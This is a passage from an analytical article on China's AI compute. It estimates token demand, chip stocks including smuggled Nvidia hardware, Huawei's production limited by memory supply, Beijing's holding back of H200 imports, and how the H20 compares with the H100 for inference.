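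The official count then passed 500 trillion tokens a day in June, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). At the same rate, that many tokens would require 26 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million worldwide by the end of 2025, so the rate cannot be right for these tokens.

Part of the explanation may be that China's official figure counts tokens used in companies' own products as well as those outside developers send through programming interfaces. Google has published both kinds of count, according to *Token正在成为AI经济学的新尺度，但我们还不会统计它* (2026), an article on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅). Outside developers sent about 28 trillion tokens a day through Google's programming interface, while all of Google's products together used 107 trillion.

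The research firm IDC counts only paid access to models. It found 2,858 trillion tokens for the first half of 2026, according to 金融界's *中国MaaS市场2026年上半年规模106.3亿元，同比增长889.4%* (2026), a summary on a financial news site. That averages about 16 trillion a day, while ChinaTalk's 50,000 H100e for business customers would process slightly less than one trillion, so the gap between reported use and estimated capacity remains even on IDC's narrow count.

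Some tokens also need much less compute than others. A model can read many tokens of a user's text at once, which takes less compute per token than writing an answer. If the same text comes up again, the operator can reuse stored results instead of processing it again. ByteDance's prices for Doubao 2.1 Pro, its flagship model of June 2026, give a rough idea of the difference. A million tokens cost 30 yuan as output, 6 yuan as new input and 1.2 yuan as stored input. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, reread the same material at each step and so use a great many stored-input tokens.

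Suppose 90% of the 140 trillion tokens were stored input, 5% new input and 5% output, and that prices reflect the compute each kind needs. The total would then take as much compute as 13.4 trillion output tokens. If ChinaTalk's rate applies to output, that would occupy 700,000 H100e, a tenth of the first answer but still three times ChinaTalk's figure for inference. The mix is invented, but IDC's numbers suggest that most tokens are indeed cheap ones. The paid market took in 10.63 billion yuan in the half-year, or about 3.7 yuan per million tokens, less than Doubao 2.1 Pro's price for new input.

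Operators can also get more tokens from the same hardware. Huxiu points out that a data centre can answer each user quickly or process more tokens in total, and suggests that Chinese providers lean towards volume and low prices. Mooncake, inference software from a Chinese research team, uses one group of chips to process questions and another to generate answers. This lets the same hardware serve 75% more requests, according to *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026), a news item from Yicai (第一财经).

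ChinaTalk's figure for inference is therefore probably too low, and the true figure may be several times higher. If inference uses 700,000 H100e and training stays the same, training's share of the chips in use falls from 23% to 9%. That would strengthen the claim that most Chinese compute isn't used for training. But China would also need far more chips for inference than ChinaTalk assumed, which would weaken the case that it has enough.

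### Platforms, start-ups and the state

A few companies do most of the large-scale buying. Alibaba's capital spending in 2025 was 123 billion yuan ($17 billion) and Tencent's was 79 billion ($11.6 billion), according to Gordon, while ByteDance expected to spend $23 billion on AI infrastructure. In October 2026 Moneycontrol, an Indian news site, reported that the three could more than double their combined capital spending to about $104 billion this year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, alone spent $94 billion in 2025. These sums also pay for buildings and power equipment, so they overstate what the companies spend on chips.

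The same article put Chinese demand for AI chips in 2026 at more than five million and supply at 3.5 million. It counted chips of different power as equal, so the shortfall is hard to convert into compute. But the platforms ordered weaker Nvidia workstation chips while renting advanced ones abroad, and they would have had little reason to do either if they had been content with their existing hardware.

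ByteDance appears to use most of its compute for its own products. Its Doubao models processed 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026. IDC counted an average of 16 trillion tokens a day across the whole paid market over the half-year. Even if ByteDance had sold all of them, they would have made up only 9% of its total. June sales were presumably above the half-year average, but not by enough to change this conclusion.

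Most of ByteDance's demand must come from heavier use, such as agents, coding and video generation, or from automated work inside its other apps, because casual chat uses too few tokens to account for it. 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026), from the technology desk of the news site iFeng, cites a report that over 200 million people a day used the Doubao app. At ChinaTalk's figure of 1,000 tokens each, they would produce about 0.2 trillion tokens a day, compared with the 180 trillion in the article's title.

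Companies rank differently by revenue than by tokens processed. IDC put Alibaba's share of revenue from paid access to language models at 46.6% in the first half of 2026, compared with 10.6% for the start-up Zhipu and 10.2% for ByteDance's Volcano Engine, according to *IDC：阿里云占中国大语言模型MaaS市场份额46.6%，位居第一* (2026) from 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn). Yet Volcano Engine handled 49.5% of the tokens on China's public clouds in 2025. The periods differ, but a company can clearly process a large share of the tokens while earning a small share of the revenue. ByteDance's Doubao app reportedly took in less than a million yuan a day. Estimates of compute demand based on revenue would therefore badly understate ByteDance's needs.

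The research firm Omdia put Alibaba's share of the broader market for AI cloud services, which includes renting out chips, at 38.1% of 56.7 billion yuan in 2025. *中国AI云市场阿里云占比38.1%稳居第一！* (新浪网, 2026), a post on the portal Sina, shows that Alibaba's cloud division publicised that figure.

The model start-ups are much smaller buyers, though they train some of China's best models. Gordon reports that Zhipu had revenue of 724 million yuan in 2025 and lost 4.7 billion yuan. That loss was less than 4% of Alibaba's capital spending. MiniMax had revenue of $79 million and an adjusted loss of $250 million. But Huxiu reports that Zhipu's annualised revenue reached $1 billion in July 2026 and that MiniMax processed 20 times as many tokens that month as in January. According to Moneycontrol, Zhipu and DeepSeek are also building data centres with large numbers of Huawei chips. If a start-up has so far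 rented its compute, this would make it less dependent on the platforms but more dependent on the supply of Chinese chips.

State bodies are the hardest group to measure because they publish neither revenue nor token counts. ChinaTalk estimates that they account for much of the 45,000 busy chips in the surveillance category and for five of the twenty organisations that train large models. They also build capacity for others. *China's AI compute centers* (Mengying Tao, 2025), written for the consultancy Sinolytics, reports that more than 30 cities were developing AI computing centres in late 2025 and that the central government encouraged them to build ahead of demand.

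### Firms that call someone else's model

Most Chinese companies that use AI belong to none of these groups. They send requests to a model that another company runs, or rent chips by the hour. More than 1.1 million companies and individual developers use Volcano Engine, according to *豆包2.1杀到生产现场*, a NetEase report by 纪 (2026). The 200 or so that use over a trillion tokens a year are about one in 5,500 of these users. China's industry ministry says over 30% of larger manufacturers have adopted AI, according to *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS*, a report by 周 and 唐 (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua.

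These companies, like the factory that rents image recognition from Baidu, depend on their supplier's chips, so the controls can affect them even if they look unaffected. If the supplier runs short of chips, its customers wait longer, pay more or get a weaker model. They also depend on the chips used to train the model, even if it now runs on Chinese hardware.

Carmakers rent GPUs from cloud companies to train driving models, so they can use AI chips without owning them. In the first half of 2026, the car industry's spending on public cloud infrastructure rose 88.1% to 8.34 billion yuan, and Alibaba and Volcano Engine together took over 60% of it, according to *阿里云与火山重分汽车云* (象先志, 2026), which draws on IDC data. For example, the carmaker Voyah invited bids for cloud services in March, and Alibaba came first with an offer of about 11.9 million yuan, ahead of Tencent and Huawei.

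IDC also noted that rental prices for AI chips that comply with the rules were rising, so part of the growth in spending came from higher prices. Gordon reports that Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu have also raised prices for their models and cloud services. The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* (2026), a Caixin story, describes how providers must choose between raising prices to ration scarce compute and protect margins, and lowering them to win customers. A small company may therefore pay more because of the rule on total processing performance, even if it doesn't know the rule exists.

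The controls cannot explain the whole price increase. Epoch AI reports that hourly GPU prices rose by about 30% across the industry in early 2026, and it thinks the most likely cause was buying by OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese customers would probably have paid more even without the controls. Also, not every request runs on an advanced chip. Alibaba opened a data centre in April that runs entirely on its own chips, and Zhipu says that domestic chips handled all the test traffic for a model it released in August. Customers' dependence on advanced chips varies by supplier and model, and they may not know how dependent they are.

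Large buyers also fare better than small ones when compute is short. Internet companies have been signing long-term agreements to secure it, according to another Securities Times (证券时报) report, *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿*. The capacity they reserve is then unavailable to start-ups and carmakers that need compute at short notice.

### Shortages and idle chips at the same time

*China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026), a July article in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, reported that rising token use had caused shortages of advanced AI computing capacity in China, while some of the country's lower- and mid-tier capacity was underused. Liang attributed the idle capacity to incompatible software, weak coordination between supply and demand, and poor scheduling.

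This supports one part of the argument that the controls don't constrain most Chinese AI companies. If lower-tier chips are idle, companies that need only those chips can presumably get them, so the controls are not holding those companies back.

Idle capacity during a shortage suggests that companies cannot easily make up for a lack of advanced chips by using more of the less advanced ones. If they could do so at a reasonable cost, companies short of compute would have moved their work to the idle chips until few were left. This counts against the view of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* quotes him arguing that China already had enough compute to build frontier AI and asking why it could not simply use several times as many chips.

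None of the three causes Liang gives for the idle capacity is slow chips. Better software could put some of that capacity to use without new chips, which would make the controls matter less. Some of it may also be in the wrong place or in units too small to be useful, because local governments built ahead of demand. The industry ministry's 71.4% utilisation figure for computing facilities does not show how much capacity is idle, because it measures the share of server racks that hold equipment, not how heavily that equipment is used.

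ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* reported that China had idle chips because many companies that had rushed to develop large models in 2023 stopped training new ones in 2024, and inference had not grown enough to use the capacity they left. It expected the surplus to end in mid-2025. Until then, a company could have cited the idle chips as evidence that China had enough compute. By 2026 the leading companies were short of compute, and Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, written after a tour of several of them, concluded that the shortage was holding them back.

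A national total like ChinaTalk's can be accurate and still misleading, because it can include capacity that nobody can use for current models. A million H100e of such capacity would raise the total without helping ByteDance or Zhipu. It would also lower average utilisation, which ChinaTalk calls the most important factor in its calculation.

### The same pattern outside China

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that Chinese AI is not unusual in putting most of its compute into ordinary uses. It calculates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta together probably have less than half. Epoch AI does not break down the remainder, but it probably includes compute used by smaller language-model developers, companies that run openly published models, and systems for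 recommendation, video, biology and robotics.

These shares include the inference that frontier labs do for their customers, so the share that goes to training frontier models is even smaller. American labs still compete fiercely for chips and pay high prices for them. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent data-centre capacity from xAI. An American or Chinese lab can be short of compute even when most of the world's chips are used for other things.

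American companies can buy any chip they like. Five of them hold 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Much of that compute goes to work outside frontier AI, but it is still largely advanced hardware. Meta's systems for choosing posts and advertisements, for example, are themselves large models and share the company's GPUs with its frontier lab. Some of this may be convenience, since a company that buys chips by the hundred thousand may not bother with a cheaper kind for lighter work. Even so, a Chinese company that runs recommendations on weaker chips has not necessarily chosen them over more advanced ones.

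## The chips inside China and what limits the supply of more

A second author at ChinaTalk estimated the national total from the supply side, adding up the chips that Chinese firms had bought, smuggled in or obtained from Chinese designers. ChinaTalk counted about 1.8 million H100e inside the country. About another million that Chinese firms rent abroad bring its total to 2.8 million.

| How China got the chips | H100e | 90% range | Main chips |
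|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 1.5 million H20s; 435,000 A100s, A800s and H800s |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million | H100s, H200s and newer Blackwell chips |
| Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 1.25 million Huawei Ascends; 1.2 million from other companies |

By number, most of these chips are less advanced. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, gives ChinaTalk's estimate as 378,000 smuggled chips, which would bring the total inside China to about 4.8 million. Foreign chips above the 2023 limits, which were either bought while China legally could or smuggled in since, make up only 17% of that total but supply 37% of the compute.

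The Chinese chips are weak only compared with Nvidia's best. ChinaTalk rates Huawei's Ascend 910B at a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,300 and the 910C at about 12,200, so an American company would need a licence to ship chips like these to China. Nvidia's H20 has less than half the TPP of either.

The 910C may perform worse than ChinaTalk's estimate of 77% of an H100. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the chip performed 60% as well as an H100. Using DeepSeek's figure would lower the total by about 110,000 H100e.

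ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million H100e can be roughly checked against an official one. A reader commenting on its article cited a government speech that put China's AI compute at the end of 2025 at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). If that refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100e.

Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States. ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million H100e for China gives a similar share, 9% of the 20 million that chip makers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The two sources are not independent, because ChinaTalk took many of its sales figures from Epoch AI.

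### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled compute is higher than ChinaTalk's, with a median of 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025 and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the compute inside China. The estimates differ mostly because Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwell-generation B200s and B300s, each with the computing power of several older chips, while ChinaTalk assumes a smaller share.

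The documented cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for nearly 90% of that compute. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. The indictment specifies $510 million worth that reached China, all in April and May 2025, but also alleges that most of the servers ordered through the scheme went there.

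The evidence in the other large case is weaker. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia's inspections found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, but nobody has shown that they went to China, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none did.

Evidence of smuggling also comes from buyers and sellers inside China. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of AI chips between April and July 2025, while the US ban on the H20 was in force. A year earlier, the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

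Journalists and prosecutors have almost certainly not found every smuggled chip, and the number they missed is largely a guess. Epoch AI thinks investigators may have detected anywhere from 10% to 80% of the diverted chips. Smuggled chips may be less useful than legal ones because Nvidia will not service them. ChinaTalk considers it unclear how well they work in large clusters.

Even the low estimate suggests that Chinese firms are not content with less advanced chips. They would have little reason to pay a smuggler's markup for an H100 without a warranty if an H20 or an Ascend worked as well.

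### Printing the processors

The controls on finished chips would matter less if China could make as many weaker chips as its firms wanted, but the United States also restricts the machines and memory needed to make them. Production has three main stages: a factory prints processor dies on a silicon wafer, a memory maker produces high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a packaging company joins the two.

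SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, now makes most of Huawei's dies. Chipmakers use lithography machines to print circuit patterns with light, and the United States and its allies do not let China buy the machines needed for the finest circuits. SMIC instead uses older machines and prints the same layer in several passes, which takes longer and costs more. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The process that Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

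A manufacturer with a less advanced process can compensate by making larger dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives the example of a factory where 70% of dies work when each is 137 square millimetres, the size of a phone chip. At the same defect density, only 12% would work if each were 800 square millimetres.

This probably explains why Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, is less powerful than its 2025 chip, the 910C. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400. In Epoch AI's example, 18% of the larger dies would work and 35% of the smaller ones. Because more small dies also fit on a wafer, each wafer would yield more than three times as many working ones. SMIC's actual defect rate may be quite different, but a larger share of the smaller dies would still work. The drawback is that the 950 does about half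 as much arithmetic as the four-year-old H100.

McGuire goes further and thinks the same step backwards may mean that SMIC made few or none of the 910-series chips. TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of US rules, after Huawei ordered them through another company. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 910Bs, with one die each, and 650,000 910Cs, with two each, for a total of 1.9 million dies. TSMC's dies would have been enough for all of these chips even if 30% had been faulty.

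Much of what ChinaTalk counts as Chinese compute may therefore have come from a Taiwanese factory. The November 2026 rule makes this harder to repeat. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that factories and packaging companies now have fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls.

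*China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) quotes Benjamin Ho, an analyst at the investment bank Maybank, as saying that SMIC is running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. The 98% figure is a poor guide to AI chips because SMIC also makes many simpler ones. The waiting time is more useful evidence, since it means that even customers who have accepted Chinese hardware cannot get enough of it, but it does not identify which stage of production is causing the delay.

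### Memory is the tightest limit

Memory currently limits how many more chips China can make. China had barely begun to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) when the United States cut off foreign supplies in December 2024. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips for lack of HBM.

Huawei did much better than that because it had bought memory in advance. Before the controls took effect, Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks of 16 gigabytes each. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 10.4 million. A 910C needs eight stacks and a 910B needs four. If one package in five fails and its memory is lost, the chips that Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025 would have used 7.6 million stacks. That leaves 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same failure rate. Epoch AI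 adds another 150,000 because it assumes that smuggled memory replaced part of the stockpile in 2025.

Epoch AI expects this reserve to run out in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's production this year shows how much depends on it:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower, ordinary memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign HBM, mostly from the stockpile |
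| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

Only 240,000 of these 1.5 million chips use HBM made in China. Chips with foreign HBM make up a third of the units and about 40% of the compute. The figure for smuggled memory is speculative because Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory.

Huawei's designs also point to a memory shortage. The 950PR and 950DT have the same processor dies, but the 950PR reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes a second and the 950DT at 4. Huawei sells the 950PR for the part of inference in which a model reads the user's text, where slow memory matters less. This is a sensible use, and Nvidia sells a chip with similar specifications. But the older 910C has twice the 950PR's memory bandwidth, and a company with plenty of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would have had less reason to release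 a newer chip with slower memory.

The weaker Chinese chips that supposedly shelter firms from the controls are getting more expensive, which suggests the same thing. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255). Cambricon quoted 20% to 30% more for its next chip, and the smaller designers MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised prices by similar amounts.

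Epoch AI had assumed the 950DT would cost about $20,000, which would have given it as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, which costs roughly $40,000. At its new price of $37,255, it offers a little over half as much. A Chinese company running its models entirely on the 950DT, Huawei's best chip, would therefore pay almost twice what an American rival using B300s pays for the same memory bandwidth, before counting electricity or software.

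A worldwide memory shortage adds to the expense caused by US rules. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to take 52% of the world's HBM this year, but even Nvidia is reducing the memory on a future flagship chip because of cost and supply. If the controls ended, Huawei would still have to outbid Nvidia and other American buyers for Korean memory. It could probably get some, since Chinese firms bought those 13 million stacks when it was still legal.

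Whether the shortage eases depends mainly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Turning a wafer into a finished AI chip takes about five months, which means much of the 2026 increase won't result in finished chips until 2027. Huawei must also share the supply with Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and other designers.

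### Packaging

Packaging places the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a base with thousands of fine connections. China is relatively strong in packaging because foreign chip companies have long sent this work to Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu. US controls also don't cover most of the machines that align and bond dies. Packaging failures waste scarce memory, but Epoch AI does not think packaging currently limits output.

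Packaging may limit the supply of Chinese AI chips later. Huawei's published plan calls for the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to be four times as fast as the 950. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to add only 20% to transistor density, so the remaining gain, more than threefold, would have to come mostly from larger dies or more dies in each package. Larger packages are harder to make, and when one fails, the parts lost are worth more. Huawei also plans to stack processor layers vertically, but not in an Ascend chip before 2030, while Nvidia expects to do so in 2028.

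### How fast Chinese output is growing

People who think the controls are failing can point to forecasts of Chinese chip production that appear to have been too low. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, and people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000 from Huawei. McGuire included a scenario with 800,000, which he called double the highest public estimates. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about 800,000 in 2025 and expects 1.5 million in 2026.

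The forecasts were wrong mainly because they underestimated Huawei's access to foreign parts. Huawei used TSMC dies and Korean memory, and obtained much of this supply before the United States closed the routes it came through. This reflects badly on how the US government designed and enforced its controls, but it is weak evidence that Chinese factories can replace those parts.

Huawei's output remains small compared with Nvidia's on any of these figures. Its 1.5 million chips equal about 880,000 H100e, while Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100e, so Huawei's share is under 4%. At the extremes of Epoch AI's range, the share reaches 6%. McGuire's high scenario, written in December 2025, put it at 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's 2025 production matched McGuire's most optimistic number, and its projected share for 2026 is still as low as McGuire expected.

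For a Chinese firm looking for chips, the number reaching the Chinese market matters more than the comparison with Nvidia, which is useful for judging the race between the two countries. An additional 880,000 H100e would add almost half to ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute inside China at the end of 2025, without counting chips from other Chinese designers. A company that needs only ordinary inference could therefore find chips easier to get even as China's share of the world's compute fell.

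The loss of the stockpile makes the next two years less certain. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100e in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, barely more than its output from all sources in 2026. Huawei could add chips with slower memory, as it has done this year, or smuggle in more HBM. But smuggling would have to grow enormously to narrow the gap with Nvidia much. Epoch AI calculates that even ten times Huawei's domestic HBM supply in 2028, which would cost over $40 billion, would raise its output to only 11% of Nvidia's.

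Epoch AI also separates the gap with Nvidia into memory supply and chip performance. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and its chips provide 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia nearly 200 times as much compute as Huawei can get from chips with Chinese HBM. By 2028, the memory gap shrinks to 11 times but the gap in compute per gigabyte grows to 9 times, for a total of about 100 times. The tightest limit would then move from memory to the processors, where the restrictions on lithography machines matter most. The 2028 gap in memory bandwidth, which matters more for inference, is only 32 times.

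Some signs suggest that Chinese memory could improve faster. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that the design packs data pins twice as densely as the chips those Korean companies now mass-produce. More pins can carry more data at once, but a design does not show that the chips can be made in volume. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found that no Chinese maker yet produced HBM in volume, even though Huawei was shipping chips with its own brand of HBM, whose supplier it had not named. That supplier may be a Chinese factory that is further along than outsiders think, or the memory may come from abroad.

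In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, China starts 18 times as many HBM wafers in 2030 as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e a year. That would be at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, but it approaches the 20 million that all chip makers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The controls could then still hold back Chinese frontier labs while most other Chinese users had plenty of chips. The estimate is rough because it requires guessing the specifications of a chip that Huawei has not yet described.

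### Beijing's limits on Nvidia chips

The Chinese government has caused some of the shortage by restricting imports. It restricted the H20 after the US government said in July 2025 that it would license the chip again. It then placed similar restrictions on the far more powerful H200, which the US government has cleared for sale to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

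In July 2026, Chinese officials told leading AI firms that they could buy some H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might be fewer than 200,000. The first deliveries followed in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's US licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland.

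By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large shipments, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. The same report, carried by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), said several major internet companies had each received about 10,000. If the 600,000 figure is right, the chips in Hong Kong equal about two thirds of the compute Huawei will produce this year. They are also much better suited to training than Huawei's chips.

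The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of H200-generation products to China under licence in the quarter to 25 October. In two smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists, H100s cost about $25,000 each before any markup. At that price, $2.4 billion buys 96,000 chips.

Earlier sales cannot explain the difference. In mid-July, a US official said only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Some of the chips may belong to sellers who have not yet been paid, some may have come through other channels, or the anonymous sources may have overstated the number. The argument that Beijing has held back H200s does not depend on that number, because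 the limit officials discussed in July was already far below what US licences allowed.

On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping H200s to China, but gave no reason. McGuire had warned that Nvidia might export three million H200s in 2026, more compute than China could itself make in any year before 2028 or 2029. The actual number appears to be a small fraction of that, and Beijing is a large part of the reason.

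Chinese officials want to protect the country's chip industry and reduce China's dependence on a supplier that Washington can cut off. They reportedly want firms to use H200s for training and Chinese processors for inference. McGuire thought China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. But Beijing kept turning away most H200s after winning access to them, so protecting Chinese chipmakers seems the more likely motive, unless Beijing is holding out for Blackwell chips.

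Guaranteed customers give Huawei and CXMT the money and experience to improve. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip buyers turn from Nvidia to local suppliers* that Chinese companies are moving their spending towards domestic suppliers. In the short run, though, the policy can do little to raise production, because Chinese chips already have a waiting list of more than a year and memory limits how many Huawei can finish. Each H200 held in Hong Kong mostly leaves a Chinese AI firm with one fewer chip this year, since there is no additional Ascend to replace it.

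Chinese AI firms still want Nvidia's products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of its weaker workstation cards, at a combined list price above $35 billion. That is twice as many units as Huawei's entire output for 2026.

In late October, a seller on the mainland's unofficial market was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is about 750,000 yuan per chip, three times what Huawei charges for a 950DT. The H200 has twice the 950DT's arithmetic speed and 20% more memory bandwidth. The server price includes other parts and is only one quote, but it suggests that buyers place a high value on Nvidia's software and reliability, in addition to the chip's better specifications.

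Washington and Beijing restrict different chips. US rules keep Blackwell chips out and limit the supply of Ascends, while Beijing has kept out most of the H200s that Washington was willing to license. The two policies are connected, because Beijing would have less reason to fear dependence on Nvidia if the United States had not cut off one chip after another since 2022. A Chinese company without enough compute usually cannot tell which government's policy caused the shortage.

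Kok and colleagues report that Ho expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best with the shortage because they invested early in data centres and hardware. He considers start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax the most vulnerable, since they would have to rent from their competitors.

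## Running finished models on weaker chips

A start-up that cannot get Nvidia's best chips can still run its models on weaker ones, some of which do surprisingly well at part of this work. Answering a request has two phases, and each depends on a different property of the chip.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

The model first reads the prompt, processing all its tokens together, so the chip fetches each parameter from memory once and uses it for thousands of tokens. Fetching is quick compared with the calculation, so arithmetic speed is the limit. Each token takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1,400 trillion operations to read a 10,000-token prompt. This takes at least 0.7 seconds on an H100, which has a peak of about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and at least 4.7 seconds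 on an H20, which has a peak of 296 trillion.

The model then writes the answer one token at a time, and memory bandwidth becomes the limit because the chip has to read the parameters again for each token. For a single request:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The 70-billion-parameter model takes up 70 gigabytes at 8 bits, which limits the H100 to writing 48 tokens a second and the H20 to 57. So the H20 is 19% faster at writing the answer, though it is almost seven times slower at reading the prompt.

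On these figures, the H20 finishes before the H100 if the prompt is less than about eight times as long as the answer. A 1,000-token question with a 500-token answer takes at least 9.2 seconds on an H20 and 10.5 on an H100. If the prompt includes a pasted document and grows to 10,000 tokens, the same length of answer takes at least 13.5 seconds on an H20 and 11.2 on an H100.

The formula also shows that a developer can get more from a weak chip by making it read fewer bytes. Storing the parameters at 4 bits halves the reading and doubles the H20's limit to 114 tokens a second, usually with a small loss of quality. The chip doesn't need to support 4-bit arithmetic, because it can expand the numbers after reading them. Many large models also use mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. This cuts the reading for a single request, although the whole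 model still has to fit in memory.

### Many requests at once

Commercial services process many requests with each read of the parameters, which is called batching. A larger batch requires more arithmetic but no more time to read the parameters, so arithmetic becomes the limit again once the batch is large enough. In this example, that happens at about 37 requests on an H20 and 295 on an H100.

The chip may run out of memory first. It must store results from the earlier text of each conversation and read them at each step, so that the model does not have to reprocess that text for every new token. A 70-gigabyte model leaves 10 gigabytes free on an H100 and 26 on an H20. The table gives the maximum total tokens per second for one chip, based on peak speeds and invented conversation sizes.

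| Load | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| One request | 48 | 57 |
| Long conversations (1 GB each) | 419, from 10 at once | 1,083, from 26 at once |
| Short conversations (0.1 GB each) | 4,188, from 100 at once | 2,114, from 260 at once |

The H20 is more than twice as productive as the H100 with long conversations and about half as productive with short ones. But operators usually spread a model over several linked chips. In a server of eight, each chip holds only an eighth of the parameters, which leaves room for many more conversations. The H100 would then lead by about 40% even with long ones, not counting the time the chips spend exchanging data. The H20 would lead again with a large mixture-of-experts model, because such models need a lot of memory and relatively little arithmetic.

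IFP's claim that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 is therefore true only for some inference. The figure dates back at least to November 2023, when Patel and colleagues wrote that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. The chip had not yet entered mass production, so they could have tested only samples, if any.

Others describe the H20 as weak, which is also correct. ChinAI's *Computing Power Shifts in the AI Inference Era*, a translation of a Chinese article based largely on an interview with the head of the cloud company PPIO, puts the H20's performance at a tenth of the H100's but still calls it more than enough for inference. A tenth is too low even for arithmetic speed, where the H20 reaches 15% of the H100's.

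### The H20 in two units

Nvidia began selling the H20 in China in February 2024, according to Epoch AI. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms bought 1.5 million of them. Those chips are equivalent to about 224,000 H100s in arithmetic speed and about 1.8 million in memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk's total for all AI chips in China, measured by arithmetic speed, is also about 1.8 million H100 equivalents.

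The choice of unit matters much less for Nvidia's best chips:

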